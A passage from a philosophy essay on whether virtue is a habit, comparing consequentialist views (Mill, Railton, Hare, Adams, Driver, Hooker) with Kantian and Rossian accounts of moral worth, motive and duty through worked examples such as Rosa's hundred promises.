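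Mill thought the only way to strengthen a weak will to do right was to make the person want virtue, by associating right acts with pleasure and wrong acts with pain. Once habit has taken over, the person acts well without thinking of the pleasure or the pain.

Habit can fix any purpose, good or bad. Mill noted that people with harmful indulgences often act from habit against their own deliberate preference, so what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". He wanted the will to do right to become habitual because pleasure and pain are too unreliable to make people act well every time, and people need to be able to rely on their own conduct and on each other's. He concluded that this state of the will is "a means to good, not intrinsically a good".

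Earlier in the same chapter, Mill said that virtue can become good in itself to someone who loves it. He compared it to money, which some people come to want for its own sake even though it is worth only what it will buy. The two passages are consistent. A woman who loves virtue takes pleasure in it, and that pleasure is part of her happiness. Her habit of willing keeps her acting well when the pleasure fails, and is valuable for what it leads to.

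### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Later consequentialists defend habits by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Act consequentialists hold that results make an act right, but it doesn't follow that people should decide by comparing results. Making the comparison is itself an act, and it sometimes has bad results.

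The nineteenth-century English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that although happiness is the ultimate standard, universal benevolence need not be "the only right or always best motive of action" (quoted in Adams, 1976, *Motive Utilitarianism*).

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1984) uses the name objective consequentialism for the criterion that the right act is the one that would do most good. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should try to work out which act that is whenever they face a choice. Railton accepts the first and rejects the second. His "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to lead the life with the best results open to her but is not committed to any particular way of deciding.

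Railton's examples of when not to deliberate are mostly ordinary. In an emergency there may be no time to compare outcomes. A timid employee who knows that he will talk himself out of asking for a raise should not deliberate about it, and a tightrope walker should not reflect on the value of concentrating. Anyone who tried to calculate how long to spend on a decision would first have to calculate how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because they have standing dispositions to give more time to some decisions than to others.

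If Railton is right, Colin may have been correct about why the purse should be returned, but he might still do more good by becoming more like Rosa.

### A hundred promises

Acting from habit can produce more good than calculating each time. Suppose Rosa and Colin each make 100 promises. Keeping a promise produces 10 units of good, but in four cases breaking it would produce 15. Rosa keeps all her promises from habit. Colin calculates each time and finds the four promises he ought to break, but he also breaks ten others by mistake, and each mistake reduces the good he produces by 8 units.

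| | Promises kept | Wrong acts | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, from habit | 100 | 4 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |
| Colin, by calculation | 86 | 10 | 1,000 + (4 × 5) − (10 × 8) = 940 |
| Someone who never errs | 96 | 0 | 1,000 + (4 × 5) = 1,020 |

Rosa does 60 units more good than Colin, even though her habit led her to keep four promises she should have broken by the act-based criterion. An act consequentialist can say both that she should have this habit and that those four acts were wrong. Acting like the person in the last row would be even better, but no real person can do that.

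The result depends on how many mistakes Colin makes and, as Railton points out, on the stakes. If Colin had made only two mistakes, he would have reached 1,004 and beaten Rosa. If breaking one of the four promises had saved a life, adding 500 units instead of 5, he would have finished with 1,435 despite his ten mistakes. A consequentialist would therefore want Rosa to set her habit aside in an emergency.

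Consequentialists could also disagree about whether Rosa's four acts were wrong. Railton judges acts by their actual results, but others judge them by the results a person could reasonably expect. Colin breaks 14 promises that all look alike to him, and this loses 60 units in total, or about 4.3 per promise. Someone who knew that she was no better than Colin at spotting exceptions should expect to do more good by keeping all 14, so Rosa did nothing wrong if acts are judged by their expected results.

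The figures leave out trust. If Colin's friends know that he reconsiders every promise, they will rely on him less, and even the promises he keeps will do less good. Mill had this in mind when he stressed how much other people need to count on one's conduct.

### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that people need two levels of moral thinking, the intuitive and the critical. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they consider how each option would affect everyone concerned. They use critical thinking to choose which principles to teach and to settle conflicts between principles.

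Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" who would be capable only of intuitive thinking. Everyone else is somewhere in between and has to judge when to trust their own calculations.

The theory offers some help to Rosa in the housing office, where her habit of comforting people in distress conflicted with her habit of making them wait their turn. If she has time, she can think critically about which matters more here. The theory is less helpful to someone who badly wants to break a promise, since that is when they are most likely to think of a clever argument for breaking it. Hare could reply that this is a good reason to make the principle of keeping promises hard to abandon.

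### Useful motives that lead to wrong acts

Rosa did not know which four promises she should have broken, but the American philosopher Robert Adams describes someone who knows he is acting wrongly by the act-based criterion and still has the motives it is best for him to have.

Adams imagines Jack, an art lover visiting Chartres cathedral for the first time. Jack planned to spend the morning there but stays all day, because he wants to see as close to everything as he can. He will miss his dinner, drive for hours at night, which he hates, and struggle to find a bed. He is now looking at some carvings on the choir screen that he does not enjoy very much, and he knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped them. An act utilitarian must say he is acting wrongly. But if Jack had cared more about maximising happiness and less about seeing everything, he would probably have enjoyed the cathedral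 as a whole much less.

An act utilitarian might try to defend the time Jack spends at the choir screen by pointing to the happiness his enthusiasm brings him. Adams replies that this happiness comes from the enthusiasm itself, not from looking at the screen. The enthusiasm also keeps him there. Because a motive can do good in ways that do not depend on the acts it leads to, the best motive can lead to an act that is not the best.

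Adams calls the view that motives are better the more useful they are "motive utilitarianism". It concerns wants and desires, which need not be habits, though a strong and lasting desire may amount to a character trait. He denies that it follows from act utilitarianism, which applies only to what people do about their motives. In one of his examples, Martha always tries to maximise happiness. She realises that she and her friends would be happier if she had stronger interests of her own, and does everything she can to develop them, but fails. Mary has always had such interests. Martha's acts have been as good as she could make them, but a motive utilitarian has a reason to say that Mary has lived better.

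Adams takes seriously the worry that "ought" can hardly express a moral obligation if it is often better for people not even to try to do what they ought to do. He prefers to limit duty to what the most useful kind of conscience would demand, a view he calls conscience utilitarianism. A conscience that troubled people over every small loss would spoil many innocent pleasures, so Jack does nothing wrong at the choir screen. But the most useful conscience would object to shoplifting, even when the harm is slight. Adams does not believe that any purely utilitarian theory of motives is correct. He thinks an industrialist's greed is a worse motive than kindness even when it does more good.

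Railton prefers to keep the act-based criterion and accept that good people sometimes fail to meet it. In his example, Juan and his wife Linda work in different places and see each other every other week. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip to be with her. He knows he could do more good by sending the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly but may still have the character he should have, because if he were less devoted to Linda, he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his lifetime.

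Juan might become cynical, but he might also learn to give up the occasional trip and remain a loving husband. Railton's argument requires that no character available to Juan would do more good than the one he has, which is hard for anyone to know about himself. Juan also has an obvious motive for believing it, because he would rather see his wife than pay for a well.

### Virtues as traits with good results

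Consequentialists can also judge which traits are virtues by their results. *Morality and Virtue* (Copp and Sobel, 2004) describes a view on which the virtues are the states of character that would do more good than others if people generally had them. It reports that Julia Driver defended a consequentialism of this kind in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), and that on her view people should act from virtue instead of consciously aiming at the best results whenever acting from virtue would do more good.

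This account of virtue is much less demanding than Aristotle's, since Driver does not require people to know what they are doing or to choose it for its own sake. She argued that some virtues depend on ignorance. Her best-known example is modesty, which she thought involves underestimating one's own merits. By her standard, Rosa's routine with purses could be a virtue if it reliably does good, whatever Rosa understands about it. Driver's account therefore gives more support than the *Ethics* to the view that a virtue is only a habit.

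Copp and Sobel note that such an account may have surprising results. Suppose rich people generally gave to hospitals only to see their names on the walls, and more modest people gave nothing. Vanity might then do more good than modesty and so count as a virtue. Driver could answer that a virtue has to do good systematically, so a single lucky effect is not enough. But if vanity did good systematically, she would have to call it a virtue, while most people would call it a useful fault.

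Thomas Hurka avoids this result by counting some attitudes as good in themselves. According to Copp and Sobel, he begins with goods such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and adds that loving these goods for their own sake is good. Virtues are attitudes of this kind. A donor who wants patients to recover has a virtuous attitude, and one who only wants to see his name on the wall does not, even if they give the same amount. Hurka also holds that loving a good is always worth less than the good itself, so the first donor's attitude is worth less than the patients' recovery.

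Hurka's theory shows that a consequentialist can treat virtue as more than a means. But it gives habit no more intrinsic value than Mill did, because what matters is that the donor cares about the patients, not whether he does so habitually.

### Codes that people can learn

Rule consequentialists use results to choose rules, and then judge acts by those rules. The best-known recent version is Brad Hooker's, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). *Virtue Ethics Must be Self-Effacing to be Normatively Significant* (Woodcock, 2021) summarises Hooker's view as holding that the best rules are the ones that would do most good if a majority of people internalised them over successive generations. Internalising a rule means acquiring the dispositions that go with it, including a readiness to follow it and to feel guilty about breaking it, so Hooker is comparing sets of moral habits as much as sets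 of rules.

Hooker counts the burden of teaching a code against it. In the promise example, a code that listed all the exceptions would produce 1,020 units if everyone followed it perfectly, compared with 1,000 for "keep your promises". Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the burden of teaching the exceptions is 30 units greater. The simple rule then wins by 10. For the same reason, Hooker would reject a code that required people to care equally about their own children and strangers, because teaching it would be extremely burdensome even if it were possible.

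The theories give different verdicts on the four promises that Rosa should have broken by the act-based criterion:

| | What he or she judges by results | Rosa's four acts |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | Acts | Wrong, though her disposition may be the best one |
| Hare | Everyday principles, and acts when there is time for critical thinking | Not the best, but sensible given what she knew |
| Adams | Motives | Not wrong, if the most useful conscience would not object |
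| Driver | Character traits | Not the best, but her trait can still be a virtue |
| Hooker | Codes that people could internalise | Right, if the best code tells people to keep such promises |

J. J. C. Smart thought that verdicts like Hooker's were irrational. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), he asked why someone who cares about human happiness should follow a rule when he knows that breaking it would do more good, and he called following the rule in such cases "rule worship". Railton adds that following the ideal rules could be disastrous if other people have not accepted them.

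Hooker has a good answer to the second point, because the best code would include a rule to prevent disasters, even when that means breaking other rules. He replies to Smart that a rule consequentialist need not start from the aim of doing as much good as possible. Hooker accepts his theory because he thinks it fits better than its rivals with people's considered moral beliefs, such as the belief that it is wrong to break a promise for a tiny gain. This makes his position consistent, but it gives no reason to accept his theory to someone who became a consequentialist because only results seemed to matter.

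### Hiding the justification

Bernard Williams, a leading critic of utilitarianism, doubted that consequentialists could separate their criterion of right action from a method for making decisions. In a passage that Adams quotes, he argued that act utilitarianism has no distinctive place unless it is "a doctrine about how one should decide what to do". In his view, the point of asking which acts are right is to help people choose, so it is unclear what the criterion is for if consequentialists tell people to stop asking.

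Adams replies first that people with a conscience also want to know whether they acted rightly in the past, and their answer may change what they do next. Second, even if asking whether an act is right is useful only for making choices, an act utilitarian need not think that people should ask it before every choice. They can ask it before important decisions and not while on holiday at Chartres. The act-utilitarian criterion is also useful for choosing which habits to form and which to teach.

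Williams also worried about secrecy. If people behave better when they do not believe consequentialism, a consequentialist may have reason to conceal it. In one version, which he called "Government House utilitarianism" after the residences of colonial governors, a small elite knows the real justification for the rules and everyone else follows them without knowing it. Some philosophers rule this out by insisting that people must always be able to teach a true moral theory openly without violating it.

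Railton rejects the openness condition. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people think like followers of Kant. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thinks this would show only that believing the theory was dangerous, not that the theory was false. He also argues that the condition begs the question, because teaching a moral theory is an act like any other, and a consequentialist will judge it by its results.

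The demon example is a good defence of the criterion, but it does not make Government House more attractive. A consequentialist can say that secretive rulers usually make mistakes, abuse their power and lose people's trust. But she has to accept that secrecy would be right if it did have the best results. Anyone who thinks people are entitled to know why they must obey a rule will see this as a serious fault in the theory.

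Secrecy is much less of a problem within one person's life. Rosa can know that the results justify her habit of keeping promises, and still keep them without thinking about the results.

### The hospital visit

Even without secrecy, it may be bad to have one reason for an act and another motive for doing it. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, loosely called this split "schizophrenia". He thought people need harmony between what they value and what motivates them.

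In Stocker's best-known example, which Woodcock retells, you are recovering from a long illness when your friend Smith comes to visit. You are delighted until you learn that he came because he had worked out that it was his duty. Whether he used a utilitarian calculation or some other theory, the visit no longer seems like an act of friendship. Smith could avoid this by coming simply because he likes you and you are ill. But then, Stocker objected, Smith's motive would have nothing to do with what he believes makes the visit right.

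*The Alienation Objection* describes two ways for utilitarians to respond. Railton's is to welcome motives that are not utilitarian. The other is to argue that concern for a particular person can be part of a utilitarian motive, since someone who wants everyone to be well wants you to be well, and may want it for your sake. The second reply is attractive, but it does not explain why Smith should care more about you than about the stranger in the next bed.

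Railton answers Stocker by comparing two devoted husbands, John and Juan. John says he looks after his wife Anne because people should help when they are in a good position to, and he knows better than anyone what she needs. Anne might well be hurt to hear this. Juan says that he loves Linda and that doing things for her means a lot to him. Only when a friend presses him about needier people does he add that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. He acts for Linda's sake, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

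To show that people can acquire such motives without fooling themselves, Railton describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells him to concentrate on the play itself. He comes to love playing for its own sake and wins more often. He doesn't need to hide from himself that he took the advice in order to win.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that Railton misidentifies the problem. Even if Juan never thinks about the general good when he is with Linda, his standing disposition to change his life if it fails the consequentialist test still governs the relationship. They think relationships differ partly in the conditions under which people would end them, so this disposition affects what kind of relationship he and Linda have.

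Railton argued that a commitment can be real even if it depends on conditions, since most friendships would not survive every change in the friends. This is true, but the conditions matter. Linda might accept that Juan would leave her if she became cruel, but she might find it harder to accept that he would leave when she had done nothing wrong, because he could do slightly more good elsewhere. Railton can reply that a man so ready to leave would not have the devoted character that does the most good. The better this reply works, the less often Juan's consequentialism will make any difference to his marriage.

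### Is virtue ethics self-effacing too?

Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if what makes an act right, according to the theory, should not be the person's motive for doing it. Many virtue ethicists took Stocker's argument as a reason to prefer their own approach, but Simon Keller replied in 2007 that virtue ethics has the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the friend in hospital will be no happier to hear that Smith came because a virtuous person would have.

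Woodcock describes an example Keller uses to make the same point about strangers. Three people help a family of hikers set up camp in a storm. Arthur helps because the hikers are cold, wet and tired, Benjamin because he wants to do something generous, and Christine because she wants to do what a fully virtuous person would do. Arthur seems the most admirable, although he is the only one who does not think about virtue.

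Defenders of virtue ethics reply that fully virtuous people are like Arthur. Julia Annas and Justin Clark argue that only beginners need to ask what a virtuous person would do, and that with experience they come to respond directly to people in need. Woodcock thinks this account of how people develop is plausible, but points out that consequentialists can say the same about Juan. He also doubts that anyone becomes wise enough never to need to stop and think. Smith should not walk past someone calling for help just because visiting hours are nearly over, and he may sometimes have to consider whether his visits are keeping him from work he has promised to finish.

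Joel Martinez argues that virtue ethicists have a milder problem than consequentialists. He takes "a virtuous person would help" as shorthand for reasons such as the fact that the hikers are cold, so it does not conflict with Arthur's motive, whereas a consequentialist's reason does conflict with a friend's motives. Woodcock answers that Martinez has compared a broad reason with a narrow one. Virtue ethicists also have to weigh friendship against justice, prudence and other concerns, and a sick friend would find "visiting you is the best way to balance all my virtues" as chilling as a consequentialist calculation.

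Glen Pettigrove suggests that virtue ethicists can avoid this problem if they recognise many basic values instead of tracing them all to one. Smith would then visit for the sake of friendship, which would not be based on any further value. Woodcock replies that even someone with many basic values will sometimes have to keep some of her most fundamental reasons out of mind.

Keller's argument removes one reason for preferring virtue ethics to consequentialism, though it does not help to show that consequentialism is true. Keeping some of one's reasons out of mind may also matter less than Stocker thought. Woodcock points out that critics offer no evidence that this harms people, and that people already do it when they put aside thoughts of their own safety to be brave, or try not to dwell on an injury in order to forgive it.

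## What role do habits play in Kantian and other duty-based ethics?

Kant devoted the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) to virtue, though many people suppose that he cared about duty at the expense of character. Stocker's patient was hurt to learn that Smith had come to the hospital because he had worked out that it was his duty, and they suppose Kant would have admired Smith for that. Louden (1986), in *Kant's Virtue Ethics*, reports that Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams both made complaints of this kind. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also explained why he did not think virtue could be a mere habit, and his reasons are connected with his view of what gives an act moral worth.

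### The shopkeeper and the helper

Moral worth is the credit an act earns from the reason someone did it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper did what duty requires, but that his act had no moral worth. He took a similar view of people who look after their lives only because they want to live. In a passage quoted in *Kant on what makes one morally worthy*, he wrote that they do so "as duty requires, no doubt, but not because duty requires".

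Kant's next example is more controversial. Some people are so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy, without any thought of their own advantage. He said they deserve praise and encouragement, but he denied that their kindness has moral worth. He imagined one of them so weighed down by his own sorrows that other people's troubles no longer move him. If he helps anyway, because it is his duty, his act has moral worth for the first time.

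Kant reasoned that sympathy leads people to do the right thing only by luck. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), the American philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of a passer-by who sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. A sympathetic passer-by would want to help, but the load may be a stolen painting.

Someone can act from duty and also want to help, as long as he does not rely on that desire. Cureton and Hill, in *Kant on Virtue and the Virtues*, explain that Kant used the example of the sorrowful helper because a good will is easiest to recognise when nothing else could explain what the person did.

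By this standard, Rosa's routine with purses has no moral worth if she returns them for no reason. Leah is a harder case. Kant would say the same of her if she ran after the owner only out of sympathy. But she was thinking of what the woman was about to lose, which is part of why returning a purse is right, so she didn't act well just by luck. If she also had the judgement of McDowell's kind person, she would wonder what someone was doing at the back door of a museum at midnight.

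### The chaplain's essay

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant denied that virtue is merely a skill or a longstanding habit of doing good, acquired by practice. He thought such a habit is only a mechanism unless it results from firm principles that a person keeps reflecting on and purifying.

The passage is confusing in English. Kant's word *Fertigkeit*, which he translated into Latin as *habitus*, appears as "habit" in one translation and "skill" in another. "Skill" is better here because Kant had other words for habits in the everyday sense.

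Kant mentioned one opponent by name, the court chaplain Leonhard Cochius, who had won a prize for an essay on how to change people's inclinations. Merritt, in *Mendelssohn and Kant on Virtue as a Skill*, points out that the essay does not explicitly discuss what virtue is. But Cochius recommended imitating good people, whose way of thinking "sneaks unnoticed" into the minds of their imitators and settles there. Kant rejected this idea. He wrote in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798) that people who only imitate others in moral matters have no character, because someone with character acts from "a source that he has opened himself".

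Kant could accept Oakeshott's view that children begin by copying the people around them, but he would deny that they have become good until they have principles of their own.

### The typesetter and the pianist

Merritt thinks that the German philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, whom Kant respected, made a better case for regarding virtue as a skill. In an essay of 1761, Mendelssohn dealt with the problem that people who try to perfect their own characters can seem too interested in themselves. Keller later raised a similar problem through the example of Christine, who helped the hikers because she wanted to do what a virtuous person would do.

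Mendelssohn's solution was practice. He defined a skill as the capacity to do something so fast that one is no longer conscious of everything one does. A beginner at the piano has to look for each key, and a new typesetter for the box that holds each letter, but after enough practice they both work almost without thinking. He wrote that people should practise virtue in the same way, until their principles turn into inclinations and they can act well "without vanity".

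Merritt objects that Mendelssohn's two examples, the typesetter and the pianist, are very different. A typesetter gets faster for a while and then has little left to improve, while a pianist can always play better and has to judge how the music should sound. In 1771 Mendelssohn added a passage saying that virtuous people attend to "the true dignity of the human being" in everything they do. Attending to dignity is more like interpreting a sonata than reaching for the letter *e*, but he kept the typesetter in the essay.

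Kant distinguished free skills from unfree ones. An unfree skill is a uniform way of acting that has become a necessity through repetition. Merritt compares it to a small child's ability to stand. When the ground shifts, the child adjusts her balance without considering whether she should. Kant said little about free skills except that they proceed from freedom. Merritt suggests that people with free skills can check what habit prompts them to do against a standard of doing it well. For example, a pianist whose fingers always speed up in one difficult bar can hear the mistake and slow down.

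A free skill is still not a virtue, since people can freely choose to become good at almost anything. Kant therefore added that the idea of the moral law guides virtuous people's actions. He expressed this law in his categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. He also thought that reason gives everyone two goals, their own perfection and the happiness of others.

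This addition helps with the forger, who was a problem for Annas's comparison between virtue and skill. However carefully the forger practises, he lacks virtue because he does not act from respect for the moral law. This solution works only if Kant was right that reason can set goals for people regardless of what they want, which many philosophers deny.

### New circumstances and new temptations

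Kant wrote that a virtue based only on habit would be "neither armed for all circumstances" nor secure against "new allurements". His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Repetition prepares people for situations like the ones in which they practised.
2. People also meet unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar temptations.
3. So habit alone does not make people reliably good.
4. Virtue does make people reliably good, so it is more than a habit.

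Habits can fail in both of the ways Kant mentioned. If a builder who wants a contract sends Rosa a case of wine at the housing office, her habit of returning lost property does not apply, because nobody has lost anything. If she finds an envelope containing £5,000 when she is about to be evicted, the habit applies but may fail, because she has never been so tempted to keep what she found.

This is a good argument against the view that virtue is only a routine, but Aristotle did not hold that view. He would say that Rosa needs practical wisdom when the wine arrives, so he would agree with Kant that her habit is not enough.

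Aristotle and Kant would disagree about the envelope. Aristotle's fully virtuous person would not be tempted to keep the money. Kant thought that no human being could count on being free of temptation, and that people need principles they will follow regardless of what they want. Experience seems to support Kant, since people with long records of honesty sometimes steal when they fall into debt. Aristotle could reply that such people were never fully honest, but then full honesty must be very rare.

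Principles can fail too. Huck Finn nearly betrayed Jim because of his principles. Kant required people to keep purifying their principles, so he could say that Huck should have examined his own.

Kant's direct criticism of Aristotle is less successful. He denied that virtue is a mean between two vices, arguing that a miser differs from a thrifty person in principle and not just in degree. The miser wants to own money, while the thrifty person wants to use it. This is true of misers, but Aristotle also said that virtuous people must have the right motive. Merritt, in *The Ancient Background of Kant's Conception of Virtue*, notes that Kant illustrated the doctrine with stock Latin phrases and lines of Roman poetry, and sees no sign there that Kant had thought hard about Aristotle.

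### Beginning again

Kant wrote that virtue "is always in progress, and yet always begins from the beginning". It is always in progress because people can approach perfect virtue but never reach it, and it always begins again because they never stop having inclinations that may conflict with duty. If virtue is not rising, he said, it "inevitably falls".

Kant concluded that moral maxims cannot be based on habit. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, including her purpose. He thought that if acting well became a habit, she would lose her freedom in choosing her maxims and so would no longer be acting from duty.

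Vujošević (2020) argues in *Kant's Conception of Moral Strength* that people need moral strength to adopt their maxims as well as to keep to them, and that they have to adopt them again in each new situation. Most scholars assume that moral strength is only for keeping to maxims a person already has. For example, a man might start doing his elderly neighbour's shopping every Friday because she needs help, but ten years later do it mainly because she praises him to the whole street. His routine is the same, so he may not notice that his maxim has changed unless he asks himself why he still goes.

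Kant need not have meant that people must stop and decide to be honest whenever a stranger asks them the time, which would be absurd. Merritt quotes notes from Kant's lectures in which he said that doing one's duty can become a skill, which makes it easier and even enjoyable. Similarly, someone who stopped drinking twenty years ago still has to refuse a glass of wine, though she finds it easier than she did in the first week.

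Kant was harsher about habit in the *Anthropology*. Valpione, in *The Vital Habit in Kant's Philosophy*, distinguishes three of the terms he used there:

| Kant's term | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| *Promptitudo* | The person can do something more easily if he wants to |
| *Habitus* | Repetition also shapes what he wills |
| *Assuetudo* | He feels an inner compulsion to go on as before |

Kant called all compulsive habits "reprehensible". One of his examples was a lawyer who had to keep touching a piece of string while he spoke in public. But Merritt points out that Kant had a different, neutral word for habit in general, so he was not condemning everything people do by routine. Valpione adds that Kant found habits useful for staying healthy.

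Kant also wrote in the *Anthropology* that virtue cannot be a skill in free lawful actions, because it would then be a "mere mechanism". Valpione takes this as a complete rejection of the idea that virtue is a skill. She compares it to Martin Luther's view that people cannot possess God's grace as a *habitus*, and that God has to give it to them again and again. Merritt thinks the passage is consistent with *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant accepted the same definition only after adding that the person is guided by the idea of the law. Merritt's interpretation is more likely, since the two books appeared only a year apart. The comparison with Luther is still helpful, except that Kant thought people have to renew their virtue themselves.

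### Strength of will

Kant defined virtue as the moral strength of a person's will in doing his duty. Cureton and Hill distinguish this strength from a good will. People with a good will have adopted a general maxim of putting duty before self-love, but they may still be weak. A driver who sincerely believes in owning up to her mistakes might scrape a parked car and leave without a note. She would then act on a particular maxim that conflicts with her general one.

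Strength is not enough without a good will. In *Kant on self-control*, Vujošević (2024) mentions Kant's example of the Roman dictator Sulla, who followed evil maxims with great self-control.

Many critics complain that Kant's virtuous person is only continent in Aristotle's sense, because she does the right thing by overcoming her desires. Baxley, in *Virtue, self-mastery, and the autocracy of practical reason*, replies with Kant's comparison between self-control and government. Kant thought that everyone has autonomy, the power to give themselves moral laws, but that people have to acquire autocracy, the power to carry those laws out. A well-governed state has no rebellions to put down, and according to notes from his lectures, Kant thought it far better for a person to "gain no victory over himself" because he needs none.

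Cureton and Hill say that Kant's virtuous person does her duty easily and cheerfully, so his ideal is not a life of constant struggle. But they add that he regarded her cheerfulness as a result of virtue or a means to it, not part of it. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that taking pleasure in good acts was part of being good.

If Dora and Leah both return every purse because they ought to, but Dora feels a pang each time, Aristotle would say Dora lacks full virtue. Kant could say she has as much virtue as Leah, and might even be more impressed by her, since he measured moral strength by the obstacles it overcomes.

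He had a good reason for this. People do not choose the temperament they were born with, so it seems unfair to think less of them for it. Cureton and Hill count it as an advantage of Kant's theory that almost anyone can become virtuous, whatever their natural feelings. Still, most people would prefer a friend who did not long to keep other people's money. Kant could agree that Dora should try to get rid of this desire but deny that merely having it makes her a worse person.

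In her later essay, Merritt argues that Kant was closer to the Stoics and was not thinking of Aristotle's continent person. Kant defined an inclination as a habitual desire, and Merritt points out that adults strengthen such desires by choosing to satisfy them. If Dora has often let herself imagine what she would do with the money in other people's purses, she is partly responsible for the pang. On this interpretation, a virtuous person has to overcome habits of desire that she helped to form, rather than hold down a part of herself that cannot reason. This describes a gambler better than a soldier who wants to run away, because the gambler chose to place his bets, while the soldier did not choose to be afraid.

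### Training a free person

Kant thought that all adults have a duty to make themselves morally better. Cureton and Hill explain that this duty strictly requires people to aim to do all their duties for the right reasons, but does not specify how much progress they must make. Kant recommended listening to one's conscience and watching for self-deceiving excuses, though he did not think any method was certain to work.

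Some of Kant's advice resembles habituation. As Vujošević notes, he believed that people have an indirect duty to cultivate their natural compassion and use it to help others. He therefore told them not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons. Someone who visits the sick every week will probably come to feel more compassion for them, much as Aristotle would have expected.

His programme for children also begins with training. According to Cureton and Hill, it has two stages:

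- Young children learn self-control by obeying rules at home, at school and in games. Adults should apply the same rules to all of them, and punish them fairly and without anger. They should not reward obedience or punish children for their motives. They should also let children make some decisions, such as choosing a bedtime within limits, and then hold them to what they chose.
- Adolescents learn to act on principles because they see that the principles are right. Teachers should not use threats or rely on examples. They should ask questions instead, such as whether it is right to tell a white lie for the common good. If a boy pushes a poorer child out of the way, his parents should tell him that he has violated "the rights of humanity", and not just that he should feel pity.

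Kant hoped that discussing such cases would give adolescents a habit of approving and disapproving of acts on moral grounds. He was therefore willing to use habits, including habits of judgement, to prepare people for virtue. In Peters's terms, Kant's children also enter the palace of reason through the courtyard of habit. But Aristotle wanted early training to teach children to enjoy good acts, whereas Kant mainly wanted it to teach them that they can control themselves and that the same rules apply to everyone.

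Kant's advice against rewards has some support from the experiment in which rewards made small children less inclined to help. His distrust of examples is harder to accept. Vigani's account of how children learn manners suggests that they can acquire motives of their own by copying people they love, and this probably still works after the age of thirteen.

### Can a habitual act have moral worth?

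Kant wrote in the *Anthropology* that acquired habit deprives good acts of their moral worth because it takes away the mind's freedom. This seems to imply that a person can become less admirable by doing her duty more often. Suppose that when Dora was young, she thought about her duty whenever she found a purse, and returning it had moral worth. Now she is forty and returns purses out of habit, without thinking first. If Kant is right, her acts have lost their moral worth.

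In *Kantian Ethics Almost without Apology* (1995), the American philosopher Marcia Baron argues that duty can work as a standing check on what people do from other motives, and need not be the motive that prompts each act. Dora may return a purse without thinking, but she is committed to acting rightly and would stop if something seemed wrong, for instance if a thief had dropped the purse. Baron thinks a sense of duty is valuable mainly because it governs a person's conduct over time.

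This also helps with the hospital visit. Smith can visit because he likes you, and his sense of duty need only make him ready to leave if, say, his own child has an accident. Few friends would object to that. Railton's Juan has a similar check, but his is more intrusive because he would have to change his life whenever it failed to do the most good.

It is less clear that a standing check gives each act moral worth. Dora would stop if returning a purse were wrong, but, as with Pollard's coasting driver, this does not show that she returns it because it is right. Herman agrees with Baron that duty can limit what people do from other motives, but thinks that an act has moral worth only if the person actually acts from duty.

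The most plausible view is that the moral worth of Dora's habitual acts depends on why she has the habit. Like the virtuous person in Cooper's reading of Aristotle, she does not have to think through her reason each time. Her acts can keep their worth if she returns purses because they belong to other people, but if she would go on returning them after she stopped caring who owned them, she is acting from the kind of compulsion that Kant condemned.

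Herman gives habits another role, which comes before deliberation. A person can't ask whether her maxim is right until she has noticed what is morally important about her situation. Someone who borrows a colleague's bicycle without realising that the colleague might want it will not ask whether she may take it. Herman thinks people learn to notice such things through what she calls rules of moral salience, which they acquire as children. These rules pick out the features of a situation that call for moral thought, such as the fact that an act would deceive or injure someone, but they do not settle what to do.

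People usually apply these rules without thinking about them, so they are close to habits of attention. The rules make Kant's theory more realistic but also more dependent on upbringing. In the town where finders keep what they find, children may never learn to see a dropped purse as someone else's property. They could be completely sincere about doing their duty and still keep the purse. Herman thinks people can criticise such rules by asking whether they treat everyone as a person who matters. But asking this is much easier in some towns than in others, which weakens the claim that virtue is equally open to everyone.

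### Right acts and good motives

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who also translated Aristotle's *Ethics*, rejected Kant's categorical imperative as the basis of duty. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, showing gratitude and helping others. These duties can conflict, and no rule ranks them in advance, so people have to judge which matters most in each case, as Rosa did at the housing office.

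Ross also separated the rightness of an act from the goodness of its motive more sharply than Kant did. A man who repays a debt only because he fears being sued does the right thing, although his motive is not good. Kant would agree, but he also thought that people have an ethical duty to do their duties from the motive of duty. Ross denied that anyone can have a duty to act from a particular motive.

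He had two main arguments. First, people can choose what to do, but they cannot produce a motive at will. Dora can decide to return a purse, but she cannot decide to be moved by a sense of duty when she does it. Second, the supposed duty would include itself. If her duty were to return the purse from a sense of duty, she would have to act from the thought that it was her duty to return it from a sense of duty, and so on without end.

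The second argument may only show that Kantians should describe the duty more carefully. They could say that Dora has a duty to return the purse and a separate duty to become someone who does such things for the right reason. Ross could accept that, because he thought people can gradually improve their motives and included self-improvement among the basic duties. Forming a good habit could then be a duty.

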